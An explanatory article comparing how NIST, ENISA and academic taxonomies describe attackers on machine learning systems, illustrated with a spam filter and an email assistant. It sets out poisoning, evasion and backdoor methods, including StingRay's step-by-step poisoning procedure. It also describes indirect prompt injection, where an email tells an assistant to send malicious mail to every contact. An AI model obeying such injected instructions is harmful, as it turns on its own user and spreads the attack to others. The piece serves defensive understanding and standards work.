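# How NIST, ENISA and academic taxonomies list what an attacker on a machine learning system can do

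## Attackers, capabilities and the frameworks that list them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit a system's dependence on data, and of defences against them. Researchers and standards bodies publish taxonomies that give agreed names to these attacks and to the people who mount them. Most describe an attacker partly by capability, meaning what that person can change, submit or supply in the system. An attacker who can slip messages into a company's training data can mount different attacks from one who can only type into a chat window, and a defence against the first may do nothing to stop the second.

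The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States agency for measurement and technical standards, maintains a taxonomy numbered NIST AI 100-2. Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists six capabilities for attackers on predictive AI, which outputs a prediction such as a class or a number, and four for attackers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Only three names appear on both lists, partly because people build the two kinds of system differently.

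### A spam filter, from training data to verdict

A mail provider that wants to keep spam out of its customers' inboxes collects old messages, and people mark each one as spam or legitimate. Each message is a sample, each mark is that sample's label, and the marked messages together are the training data. Learning from labeled samples is called supervised learning.

The provider's engineers run training code over the data. This code consists of their own program and the libraries it calls, many of which are open source. The code sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In a very simple filter, each word in the vocabulary has one parameter, a positive or negative weight, and a message's spam score is the sum of the weights of its words.

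More exactly, let x₁, …, xₙ be the messages, y₁, …, yₙ their labels, and f(x; θ) the filter's output for message x when the parameters have the values θ. The training code looks for the θ that makes this average as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here ℓ is the loss function, which grows as the output departs from the label. The formula helps show where an attacker can interfere. An attacker who inserts a new pair (x, y) changes the average that the code minimises. One who can insert a message but not choose its label has less control over that change. An attacker who edits the code can replace the formula, and one who overwrites θ afterwards doesn't need it.

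After engineers check the filter on messages that were not in its training data, they put it into service. New mail arrives without labels, and the filter returns a class for each message, often with a confidence score. NIST calls these live inputs "testing samples", which can mislead newcomers because they are customers' real mail, not the messages used in the check before release.

A provider may also retrain its filter on recent mail, using the messages that customers report as spam. Anyone who can send mail can then potentially contribute training samples. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless with access to only 1% of the training messages.

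### An email assistant and its context

An email assistant might search a user's mailbox, summarise threads, draft replies and, with permission, send them. A language model generates its text, and the firm that sells the assistant probably did not train that model.

Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the training with InstructGPT, an earlier model from OpenAI. It has more stages than the spam filter's:

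1. In pre-training, the developer gathers a very large quantity of low-quality text from the internet and trains the model to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nobody labels anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer. The quantities are enormous: by one estimate that the NIST authors cite, a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens.
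2. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply a much smaller, high-quality set of ideal assistant responses, and the developer continues training on those, still with next-token prediction as the task.
3. Human feedback comes next. People compare responses, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn a high reward.

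Pre-training gives a model its general abilities, including some unwanted ones. Developers use later training stages to bring its outputs closer to what people prefer and to reduce harmful outputs. An attacker who wants to restore the unwanted abilities can therefore target those later stages.

The developer then either releases the model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download and modify, or keeps them and sells access through an interface that other programs send requests to. That choice determines much of what an outsider can do. An attacker's options also depend on who carries out each stage of the work. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's previous edition, contrasted the older pattern, in which one organisation collected the data, labelled it, trained the model and deployed it, with the newer one, in which an application developer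 starts from a third party's model. The mail provider may control every stage of its spam filter, while the seller of the email assistant depends on other organisations for most of them.

The largest difference arises after training. A language model produces its output from a context, the text that the application assembles for it at runtime. The email assistant's context starts with a system prompt, which contains the seller's instructions, followed by the user's request. To help answer the request, the software may also look up relevant documents, here emails, and add them to the context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the assistant is an agent, meaning that its output can trigger actions such as running a search or sending a message, the software also adds the results of those actions to the context.

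Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail, and eight messages have come in from eight outsiders. The outsiders have written most of the text the model reads, though none of them is the user or has touched the training data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of these applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. They compare the flaw to SQL injection, in which text from a form field runs as a database command. A hostile message sent to a spam filter affects only its own score until somebody retrains the filter, but a hostile message in the assistant's context can change how the model handles the other seven.

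### Goal, knowledge and capability

Taxonomies separate three properties of an attacker that everyday talk about "powerful hackers" runs together.

For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three attacker goals: availability breakdown (other people can no longer get timely, reliable service), integrity violation (the system produces outputs that suit the attacker) and privacy compromise (restricted information leaks). For generative AI they add misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. The 2024 edition used the term "abuse" instead. In SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, Apostol Vassilev said the name was changed to cover a wider range of exploits and to match other standards.

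An attacker's knowledge of the system can be white-box, gray-box or black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and uses the same interfaces as ordinary users. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture but not the parameters.

Capability is what the attacker can do to the system, as distinct from the attacker's goal and knowledge. For example, a spammer's goal is to get one advertisement into people's inboxes, which is an integrity violation. The spammer has gray-box knowledge, knowing that the filter adds up word weights but not what the weights are. The spammer's capability is to send mail to any address, including an account opened for testing, and see which folder it lands in.

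If a copy of the weights leaks, the spammer knows much more and can calculate which words to swap instead of relying on trial and error. The spammer's capability is unchanged, since they can still send mail but cannot alter the weights. By contrast, an employee of the provider with permission to overwrite the weights file has a formidable capability but may know nothing about machine learning. The goal can also change while knowledge and capability stay the same, as Nelson and colleagues demonstrated. Besides an attack that made SpamBayes unusable for everyone, they built focused attacks that stopped a victim from receiving particular messages.

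Capabilities are harder to separate from knowledge when the attacker can query the model. Sending inputs and seeing outputs is something an attacker does, so NIST classes it as a capability, but it also gives the attacker information. Enough answers can reveal a good deal about the model's parameters, and Vassilev and colleagues remark that attackers often extract a model as a step towards stronger attacks that need white-box or gray-box knowledge. A description of the attacker that is fixed at the start misses this gain in knowledge.

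### The attacks by name

The attack names below follow NIST's usage.

| Attack | What the attacker does | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts a model through its training data or its parameters | A spammer gets doctored messages into the filter's next training run |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour, by poisoning, that a trigger in the input sets off | The filter passes any message that contains a certain odd phrase |
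| Evasion | Alters an input at deployment so that a trained model gets it wrong | A spammer rewords an advertisement until the filter passes it |
| Privacy attack | Draws out restricted information about the training data, the model or material that the model can access | A stranger recovers a phone number from the text on which a developer trained the assistant's model |
| Model extraction | Works out a model's architecture or parameters, usually from its answers to queries; a privacy attack | A rival sends the filter many messages and builds a working copy from the verdicts |
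| Direct prompt injection | As the system's user, types instructions that override those of the application's builder | A user talks the assistant out of a limit in its system prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | Plants instructions in outside material that the application will place in the model's context | A stranger emails the user a message with commands for the assistant |

In direct prompt injection the user is the attacker, while in indirect prompt injection the user is usually a victim and may never see the malicious text. SC Media highlights a case from the 2025 edition that fits the email assistant, in which an email contains instructions to send malicious mail to everyone in the user's contact list. Any recipient with a similar assistant can then pass the attack on.

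The meaning of "direct prompt injection" has also narrowed. The 2024 edition by Vassilev and colleagues applied the term to any user text meant to alter a language model's behaviour. The 2025 edition uses "direct prompting attack" for that broad category and keeps "injection" for cases where the user's text is combined with instructions from a more trusted party, such as a system prompt. In both editions, a jailbreak is a direct attack meant to get past restrictions on the model's output.

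### Who wrote the frameworks, and for whom

The academic taxonomies begin with *Can machine learning be secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which proposed a taxonomy of attacks and a set of defences, with applications including intrusion detection and spam filtering. The taxonomy mainly distinguishes attackers who can affect training from attackers who can act only on the trained model's inputs. In a later article, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues applied it to the spam filter SpamBayes to show that it could guide the design of attacks.

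Other researchers classified attackers differently, each for their own purpose. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and co-authors treated logic corruption, their term for tampering with the learning algorithm itself, as a separate category. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli published a largely historical survey in 2018 that follows the field through computer vision and cybersecurity. The same year, Octavian Suciu and co-authors offered a framework for gray-box attackers, who have some knowledge and some access. They all wrote for other researchers, who need to state precisely which attacker an experiment assumes.

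ENISA, the European Union's agency for cybersecurity, published reports in 2020 and 2021 for organisations that need to protect their AI systems. The reports start with assets, meaning anything in an AI system's life cycle that needs protection, and the threats to them. They do not list an attacker's capabilities separately.

NIST's first attempt at a taxonomy was *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, October 2019). They reviewed more than a dozen surveys, with work by Barreno, Papernot and Biggio among their sources, and merged the terms that recurred. They wrote mainly for machine learning researchers and practitioners, and hoped to move them towards a standard vocabulary. Because they modelled the taxonomy on risk assessment, its top level consists of attacks, defences and consequences. They sorted attacks by target, technique and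 knowledge. Capability has no heading of its own, but much of what it covers appears under technique, where the entries include data injection, label manipulation and logic corruption.

NIST never finalized that draft. It withdrew it on 8 March 2023 and published a replacement draft the same day. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) made capability a separate dimension, with a single list of six entries for every kind of system, including large language models. The intended readers also changed, to the people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. After public comment, NIST published the final edition in January 2024, with separate taxonomies for predictive and generative AI and a separate list of capabilities for generative AI. The March 2025 edition revised that second list and added co-authors from the AI safety and security institutes of the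 United States and the United Kingdom.

The March 2025 edition of the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues was still current in October 2026. The only later entries on NIST's page for the report are a corrected file from April 2025 and a June 2025 note about an error on one page, which NIST intends to fix in a future update. The guidance is voluntary. It leaves out attacks on the platforms that host AI systems, which it assigns to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, so the ability to steal an administrator's password is not on either list.

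### Six capabilities and four

NIST's names for the capabilities, and the lists on which each has stood, are these.

| Capability | Oprea and Vassilev, March 2023 draft, all systems | Vassilev and colleagues, January 2024, generative AI | Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025, predictive AI | Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025, generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | yes | yes | yes | yes |
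| Model control | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Testing data control | yes | no | yes | no |
| Label limit | yes | no | yes | no |
| Source code control | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Query access | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Resource control | no | yes | no | yes |

Of the two 2025 lists, the generative one leaves out testing data control, label limit and source code control, and adds resource control.

Testing data control and label limit were never on a list for generative AI. Source code control was on the January 2024 list, but the revision that added model control removed it. An explanation for one of these absences may therefore not hold for the others. A capability might be absent because generative systems offer nothing for it to act on, because another entry now includes it, or because the authors had no attack in mind that needed it.

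The wording of the lists leaves room for all of these. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues write that an adversary might use "six types of capabilities", but for generative AI they write only that the capabilities "include" the four. A reader who takes the shorter list as complete could wrongly conclude that nobody can tamper with a language model's source code. In the 2024 edition they introduced the four as "novel" capabilities, although training data control had headed the list for all systems ten months before.

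## Academic models: influence, access and knowledge

### Influence over training

Barreno and colleagues classify an attacker's influence as either causative or exploratory. A causative attacker alters the training process by influencing the training data, while an exploratory attacker uses other techniques without altering training, such as probing the trained model for information. Nelson and colleagues acted as causative attackers when they put doctored messages into the training data of SpamBayes, a spam filter. A spammer who rewords an advertisement until it gets past the filter is an exploratory attacker.

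An attack's class also affects the costs of mounting and resisting it. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) analyses those costs and gives a formal structure to the contest between attacker and defender.

Influence is harder to apply to a system that keeps learning. If the mail provider retrains its filter every Friday on messages that customers have reported, one advertisement, sent once, can be an exploratory attack on Monday, when the filter scores it, and a causative attack on Friday, when the provider trains the filter on it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) remark in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, that such attacks on continuously trained systems are common in spam detection and network intrusion detection.

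Influence also does not measure how much of an input an attacker can change. A spammer who can change three words and one who can rewrite the whole message both carry out exploratory attacks, although the second is much more likely to get past the filter.

### Capability as a set of allowed changes

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli kept influence and added limits on what an attacker can do to the data in a given application. Malware authors, for instance, must alter their code without breaking it. If a detector inspects code without running it, they can add instructions that never run, which can raise the detector's count of an instruction but not lower it.

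Their version of influence differs a little from the original. A causative attacker can manipulate both training and test data, and an exploratory attacker only test data, so the causative attacker is always more powerful. This leaves out some plausible attackers. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes one who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. This attacker may be able to supply training samples but cannot modify the competitor's app.

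To state the limits mathematically, let D_c be the samples the attacker starts with and Φ(D_c) the set of all versions the attacker could turn them into. A more capable attacker has a larger Φ(D_c).

The attacker's knowledge has four components, θ = (D, X, f, w). Here θ is what the attacker knows, and w takes over the role that θ plays in the usual training formula. For the spam filter:

- D is the training data, the messages that people have marked.
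- X is the feature set, meaning what the model measures about each input. For this filter it is the vocabulary of words that count.
- f is the learning algorithm, along with the function that it minimises.
- w is the set of trained parameters, here the word weights, and any settings chosen before training.

Biggio and Roli put a hat on any component that the attacker has to estimate or replace, which gives four standard cases.

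| Case | Knowledge | The spammer's position |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | (D, X, f, w) | Has the marked messages, the vocabulary, the method and the weights |
| Gray-box, surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | Knows the vocabulary and method, collects similar mail and trains a copy |
| Gray-box, surrogate learner | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | Knows the vocabulary but must guess the method too |
| Black-box | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Has to estimate everything |

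They call the last case "zero-knowledge" but argue that the name overstates the attacker's ignorance. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the features are pixels and roughly what kind of pictures the developer trained it on. Attackers need some knowledge of this kind to succeed. For example, if a malware detector analyzes programs as they run, adding code that never executes won't change its verdict.

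The attacker's goal becomes an objective function A, which returns a higher number the better the manipulated samples serve that goal. The best attack is then

D_c* ∈ arg max A(D_c′, θ), over all D_c′ in Φ(D_c)

In the formula, the attacker searches the changes they can make for the one that works best as far as they know. Goal, knowledge and capability each have a separate place in it.

For evasion, Φ usually requires the altered input x′ to lie within a distance d_max of the original x and each feature to stay between a lower and an upper bound. Setting both bounds to a feature's original value freezes that feature. Biggio and Roli suggest freezing the background pixels in attacks on physical objects, where the attacker can change only the object.

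### The spam filter worked through

A spam filter might have a vocabulary of six words and flag any message that scores above zero. It learns by a crude rule, setting each word's weight to the number of spam messages that contain the word minus the number of legitimate messages that do. The spammer doesn't know these weights but has estimated them from a separate collection of mail.

| Word | True weight, w | Spammer's estimate, ŵ |
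|---|---|---|
| pills | +5 | +4 |
| free | +3 | +3 |
| order | +2 | +2 |
| thanks | −1 | −3 |
| meeting | −3 | −4 |
| agenda | −5 | −1 |

The advertisement contains "pills", "free" and "order" and scores 10. The spammer can add or delete words but must keep "pills", since that is what they are selling. This leaves five possible changes. The spammer will make at most three of them so that the message stays readable, which gives 26 possible messages, counting the original. These messages are Φ. The objective A is the negative of the spam score.

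A white-box spammer adds "agenda" and "meeting" and deletes "free". The score falls to 10 − 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, and the filter passes the message.

A gray-box spammer works from the estimates, which give the original message a score of 9. The best three changes appear to be adding "meeting" and "thanks" and deleting "free", for an expected score of −1. The true score is 10 − 3 − 1 − 3 = 3, so the message goes to the spam folder. Both spammers could choose from the same 26 messages. The gray-box spammer could improve the estimates by sending trial messages to a test account, which would change ŵ but not Φ.

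The best white-box score falls as the attacker is allowed more changes, from 10 with none to 5 with one, 2 with two and −1 with three. Biggio and Roli recommend testing real systems like this, at increasing attack strength, because a classifier that is more accurate on clean data may deteriorate faster under attack. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot, the iCub, sorts camera images into 28 kinds of object. They added a rule that rejected images too unlike the training examples. The rule helped when Φ allowed only small perturbations and failed when it allowed larger ones, even though the altered pictures still looked nothing like a different object.

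The same formula covers poisoning. Suppose a rival wants the filter to block a customer's message containing "thanks", "meeting" and "agenda", which scores −9. The rival can send mail that customers will report as spam, so D_c is now a batch of messages for the next training run. Each one that contains all three words raises the target's score by 3 after retraining. Three such messages bring it to 0, which still passes, and a fourth brings it to 3, which is blocked. To compute A for any candidate batch, the rival has to work out what the filter would learn from it, so every step of the search includes a training run. The attack also leaves "thanks" with a weight of +3, so other people's polite messages start to look like spam.

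Specifying the attacker helps designers avoid overestimating a system's security. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested their detector for malicious PDF files against the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of. It succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious examples when the detector used a nonlinear classifier, and they attributed this to the nonlinearity. Biggio, Roli and their co-authors then evaded such classifiers with an attack that followed the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest. The earlier strategy had suited linear models, so its low success rate did not show that the detector could resist other attacks.

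### Access from weak to strong

Papernot and colleagues use "capabilities" more broadly, to cover both the actions and the information available to an attacker. For training, they begin with an attacker who only reads some or all of the training data, or a summary of it, which they call "arguably" the weakest attack. The attacker can use that data to train a substitute model and test inputs on it before submitting them to the real one. They then describe attackers who change the data by injecting new samples or modifying existing ones. They end with logic corruption, in which the attacker tampers with the learning algorithm and so controls the model itself. They describe this attack as very powerful and difficult to defend against.

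They don't rank injection against modification. Modification seems more powerful, because an attacker who injects messages has to outweigh the honest ones already there, while an attacker who modifies messages can remove the honest ones. Logic corruption has no equivalent in Biggio and Roli's formula, since Φ contains only data. Backdoors in pre-trained networks that attackers publish for others to adopt therefore fit awkwardly. Biggio and Roli's summary table puts them under training data, although the attacker may have altered the network directly.

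Papernot and colleagues tabulated published attacks on trained models by what the attacker knew and could access. In their table, "misprediction" means any wrong output, and "source-target misprediction" means making the model assign a particular input to a particular wrong class. An attacker who works "through the pipeline" cannot edit the model's input directly, so they must change something that a camera or other sensor will record. For example, Alexey Kurakin and co-authors printed altered images, photographed the printouts and found that an object recognition model still misclassified them.

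| Knowledge of the model | Access to input and output | Training data | Attacks in the literature by 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Full | No | Misprediction, source-target misprediction, training data extraction |
| White-box | Through the pipeline only | No | Misprediction, source-target misprediction |
| Black-box | Input and output | No | Misprediction, membership inference, training data extraction, model extraction |
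| Black-box | Input only | Yes | Misprediction, model extraction |
| Black-box | Input only | No | Misprediction |
| Black-box | Through the pipeline only | No | Misprediction |

According to the table, researchers had shown membership inference, which reveals whether a given person's record was in the training data, for black-box attackers but not for white-box ones. White-box attackers can do it too, because anyone who has the model can run the same attack with the same queries.

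If one attacker can do everything another can, any attack open to the weaker is also open to the stronger, and a defence that stops the stronger also stops the weaker. This inference is the main benefit of ordering attackers, and a plain list doesn't support it. In Biggio and Roli's notation, when one Φ contains another and knowledge is the same, the maximum of A over the larger set cannot be lower. A researcher can therefore test a defence once, against the strongest attacker worth worrying about. Biggio and Roli justify white-box testing this way, as a bound on the damage.

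A list of separate capabilities doesn't show whether an attacker with query access is more worrying than one with control of the training data. Most real pairs of attackers can't be ranked by inclusion either, because each can do something the other can't. For example, a clerk may be able to read every marked message but change none, while an outsider can get one message into the training set but can't read them all. Papernot and colleagues put reading at the bottom of their ranking, which is a judgement about likely harm. That may be why they wrote "arguably".

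### Readable and writable features

The model by Suciu and colleagues grades attackers separately along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- Features: which of the model's features the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm and its parameters.
- Instances: which labeled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which of the model's features the attacker can write, meaning modify.

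Feature knowledge and leverage are both subsets of the same list of features, which makes it easy to compare what an attacker knows with what they control. This is useful for one of the test systems, which uses Twitter posts and entries in public vulnerability databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. An attacker can read all of these features but can change only those that come from Twitter, by posting. Calling this attacker "white-box" would be accurate but would leave out this limit, which is their main obstacle.

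Conversely, an attacker may indirectly change a feature without knowing its exact value, or even that the system uses it. For example, someone who posts tweets to alter word frequencies also alters features based on the number of tweets.

Researchers had been using "black-box" for attackers with very different knowledge. Suciu and colleagues cite one paper in which the black-box attacker knows every feature and another in which the attacker sees only raw data. In the longer version (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018, *Technical Report*), they went through earlier attacks and checked whether the researchers had specified a limit for each dimension and whether they had tested it. For a well-known evasion attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, the algorithm dimension is clear because the attacker needs the model and its parameters. The instances dimension is irrelevant because the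 attack doesn't use the victim's training set, and the features dimension isn't mentioned.

FAIL has no dimension for the attacker's ability to modify the algorithm, so it does not cover logic corruption. It also has no dimension for control over labels, which Suciu and colleagues assume the attacker lacks.

### The StingRay experiment

To try out the model, Suciu and colleagues built StingRay, a poisoning attack that aims to make a classifier misjudge one chosen target and leave everything else alone. The attacker can put samples into the training set but cannot decide their labels. The samples must look ordinary individually, must do little collective damage, and must still work on the victim's model after the attacker has tested them only on a local copy. The technical report gives the procedure:

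1. The attacker picks a base sample that is close to the target and already has the label that the attacker wants the target to receive.
2. The attacker changes some of its features to match the target's. For a malicious Android app, this means taking some of its permissions, API calls (calls to functions that Android provides) and URL requests and adding them to a harmless app.
3. If the new sample damages the local model's performance too much, the attacker discards it.
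4. Otherwise the attacker adds it to the poison set, retrains the local model and checks whether the target now gets the wrong label.
5. The attacker repeats this until the attack works locally with enough samples to spare, or until the budget runs out. If overall performance has dropped too far, the attacker gives up.

The attack could fail if whoever labels the samples recognises the disguise. The team tested this for Android apps with VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products. They built 19,632 altered apps and excluded those whose unaltered originals VirusTotal now considered malicious. VirusTotal labeled 10,536 of the remaining 11,847 apps (89%) harmless.

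They ran StingRay with complete knowledge against four systems. The last column gives the poisoned model's performance divided by the clean model's.

| System | Attacks | Maximum poison samples | Average used | Success | Performance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (neural network) | 100 | 64 | 16 | 70% | 0.97 |
| Android malware detector (linear model) | 1,717 | 425 | 77 | 50% | 0.99 |
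| Exploit predictor (linear model) | 1,932 | 20 | 7 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Data breach predictor (random forest) | 2,002 | 50 | 18 | 34% | 0.98 |

The attacks' success varied with the attacker's leverage. The exploit predictor, which uses database features the attacker cannot change, held up best. The 34% success rate against the breach predictor combines two scenarios. In one, the attacker had compromised a blacklist and could change the records of many organisations. In the other, the attacker had infiltrated a few organisations and used them to change their reputation on every blacklist. Attacks succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% in the other, where leverage was limited.

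Existing defences did little against StingRay. Reject on Negative Impact discards training samples that individually lower performance. StingRay's samples are built not to do this, and the defence caught none of them on the malware detector. Micromodels, which compares models trained on different periods of data, corrected 55% of the errors on the breach predictor but lowered the performance ratio to 0.91. On the malware detector, it rejected the entire training set.

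Suciu and colleagues then weakened the attacker along one dimension at a time. The first number in each cell below is the success rate on the attacker's local copy. The second is the success rate on the victim, counting only the attacks that had succeeded locally.

| What the attacker lacked | Image classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 78%, 70% | 50%, 50% |
| Some features | 84–87%, 63–71% | 77–79%, 3–12% |
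| The exact algorithm | 75–83%, 65–67% | 38–42%, 33–35% |
| Some or all training instances | 70–82%, 62–69% | 36–69%, 21–29% |
| Some leverage | 80–83%, 70–78% | 32%, 32% |

On the malware detector, hiding features hindered attackers far more than any other restriction did. Attackers who knew 20% of the features believed they had succeeded in 79% of attempts but had succeeded in 3%. The gray-box spammer also overestimated its success, but by much less. On the image classifier, no restriction on attackers' knowledge made much difference.

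In some of the image experiments, more restricted attackers did better. Attackers with limited leverage succeeded up to 78% of the time, against 70% for the white-box attacker, and attackers who could not see 66% of the features did better than those who could not see 39%. The paper suggests that discarding some of the changed pixels made the poison less conspicuous. An attacker with a larger Φ could always leave those pixels alone, so the best possible attack can't get worse as Φ grows. But this inclusion argument can fail for a particular piece of attack code such as StingRay, which follows a fixed method and doesn't necessarily find the best attack. Chance may also explain part of the eight-point difference, since each image figure rests on 100 attacks and training varied from run to run. Even the white-box attacker's local success rate differed from the real one, which the paper attributes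 to randomness in the software.

Evasion was more sensitive to limits on the attacker. An existing attack, JSMA, succeeded 80% of the time against a classifier of handwritten digits when the attacker had full knowledge. The rate fell to 3% when the attacker could not see a frame of pixels covering 32% of the image. When the attacker could see every pixel but change only 18% of them, the rate was 4%. It rose to 34% when the attacker could change 41% of the image and to the full 80% at 62%, so being able to change more than that added nothing. At the low end, seeing pixels and being able to change them were about equally important.

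### Is reading the weights a capability?

If somebody copies the mail provider's weights file but cannot change the original, Papernot and colleagues would call this access a capability. They reason that attackers on a finished model cannot modify the training data or the parameters, so these attackers differ mainly in "their capability of accessing (but not modifying)" the model's internals. Biggio and Roli count the same access as knowledge, because the weights, w, are one of the four components of θ, which represents what the attacker knows.

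Like Biggio and Roli, NIST treats read access as knowledge rather than as a capability. The 2025 lists by Vassilev and colleagues include model control, the power to alter parameters, but have no entry for reading them. Training data control likewise means inserting or modifying samples. An attacker who can only read the parameters or the training data has white-box or gray-box knowledge. Reading still matters under this scheme, since Vassilev and colleagues mention attackers who extract a model to prepare a stronger attack. The exception is query access, which is on both lists although it alters nothing.

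The six-word filter example supports separating what an attacker knows from what an attacker can do. With the same 26 messages to choose from, knowing the true weights let the spammer reach a score of −1 instead of 3. A fourth change would also have helped the gray-box spammer, who would have deleted "order" and reached a true score of 1, still not enough to get past the filter. Different measures reduce these two advantages. The technical report by Suciu and colleagues classifies defences by whether they keep something secret from the attacker or limit what the attacker can do. A provider can hide its vocabulary. It can also use features that a sender cannot influence, such as the age of the sending domain, which would help even if the vocabulary leaked.

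People who know a model's weights have usually done something to get them. Papernot and colleagues point out that developers compress models and install them on smartphones, where an attacker may recover the internals by reverse engineering. Whoever controls access to the weights file decides who can read it as well as who can write to it, so a threat model that mentions only write access is incomplete.

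*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists access and knowledge separately, with eleven access capabilities and eight items of knowledge. It builds on a NIST scheme for assessing risk in company networks, which is separate from AI 100-2. An attacker may have access to the whole pipeline, the model, its predictions, raw data, training data, labels, validation data, surrogate data or sensor data, or may be able to send queries that return either the model's confidence in every class or only its decision. Knowledge ranges from the complete pipeline to a general idea of the task. An attacker can therefore know a model without having access to it, for example when a company uses a public model and the attacker knows exactly which one but cannot reach the company's copy.

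The purpose of the splitting is to score how severe each attack is. Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts in security and machine learning to compare attributes in pairs, for instance whether surrogate data or sensor data is harder for an attacker to obtain. The experts agreed strongly, with a coefficient of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They judged access harder to obtain than knowledge, access to the deployed model file hardest of all, and surrogate data and sensor data easy. Attacks that require less of the attacker score higher, so the most severe included evasion by an attacker who sees only the model's decisions, and model extraction by queries. Poisoning scored relatively low despite its impact, because it requires write access to the training set.

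The list doesn't separate reading from writing. It gives "training data access" as a requirement both for poisoning, where the attacker must change the data, and for some membership inference attacks, where the attacker only needs to read it. A company that grants an analyst read-only access to its training data has to work out which of the listed attacks are still possible. The experts' difficulty ratings also average over very different systems. They rated training data as difficult to reach, but when a mail provider retrains its filter on reported messages, anyone with an email account can add to the training data.

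## ENISA: assets and threats instead of attacker powers

The academic models begin with an attacker, whereas ENISA begins with assets, which its *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) defines as anything of value to a person or organisation. The agency takes its view of risk from ISO 27005, a risk management standard: "Threats abuse vulnerabilities of assets to generate harm for the organisation". A threat in this sense doesn't need an attacker, so a flood in a data centre or an engineer's mistake counts as one.

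### How the 2020 report is built

ENISA first divided the life of a machine learning system into twelve phases: business goal definition, data ingestion, data exploration, data pre-processing, feature selection, model selection or building, model training, model tuning, transfer learning, model deployment, model maintenance and business understanding. A mail provider building a spam filter would go through most of them, from deciding what the filter is for to retraining it as spam changes. Transfer learning means starting from a model that someone else trained, as the seller of an email assistant does.

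In a footnote to the life cycle, ENISA assumes that the data sources are protected and secure. That may be reasonable for a bank that trains a model on its own records, but not for an email assistant, which reads whatever outsiders send. ENISA's own list of threats departs from this assumption by including compromised data brokers.

The agency then listed the assets in each phase and sorted them into six categories. Its annex defines 72 of them.

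| Category | Number of assets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | Raw data, labeled data sets, training data, testing data |
| Models | 11 | Training algorithms, hyper-parameters, model parameters, trained models |
| Actors | 8 | Data engineers, data brokers, cloud providers, end users |
| Processes | 13 | Data collection, data labelling, model tuning, model maintenance |
| Environment/tools | 16 | Libraries, cloud, processors, communication networks |
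| Artefacts | 14 | Access control lists, data indexes, data governance policies, use cases |

Hyper-parameters are settings that people or search programs choose, because the model cannot learn them from the data. An access control list records who may read, change or run each file. ENISA uses "testing data" to mean examples held back for a final check of the model, not the live inputs that NIST calls testing samples. ENISA has no separate asset for live inputs, and the closest is raw data, which covers any information gathered for analysis.

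ENISA describes seven kinds of threat actor, mainly by motive:

- Cybercriminals want profit, and might hack a chatbot to steal credit card data.
- Company insiders, including contractors, have access to the organisation's networks. Some steal or sabotage a dataset on purpose, and others corrupt it by accident.
- Nation states and other state-sponsored attackers look for weaknesses in AI systems in order to harm another country or gather intelligence.
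- Terrorists seek physical damage or loss of life, and might use hacked driverless cars as weapons.
- Hacktivists mostly have ideological motives, and may attack a system to show that they can.
- Script kiddies lack the skill to write their own attacks and run other people's programs.
- Competitors attack rivals to gain market share.

To connect threats to assets, ENISA sets out a method in five steps:

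1. Decide which security properties the system should have.
2. Map its components, their interactions and the external systems they depend on.
3. Pick out the assets that need protection.
4. Identify threats that would make those assets fail to meet the objectives.
5. Determine, usually from known attacks, whether the system is vulnerable to those threats.

The agency left most of the fifth step for later work on specific applications, because vulnerability depends on how a particular system is set up. For each threat, it recorded the possible impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, then used rules to derive the effect on other properties. For example, safety may suffer whenever integrity or availability does.

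The result is a list of 74 threats in eight categories. Some threats appear in several categories, so the annex has 96 entries.

| Category | Meaning | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity/abuse | Malicious acts meant to steal, alter or destroy a target | 39 | An insider changes hyper-parameters |
| Eavesdropping, interception, hijacking | Listening to, interrupting or seizing someone else's communication | 5 | A thief copies data in transit |
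| Physical attacks | Destroying, altering, stealing or gaining unauthorised access to physical assets | 5 | An intruder damages servers |
| Unintentional damage | Accidental harm that makes something fail or become less useful | 19 | A developer exposes data by mistake |
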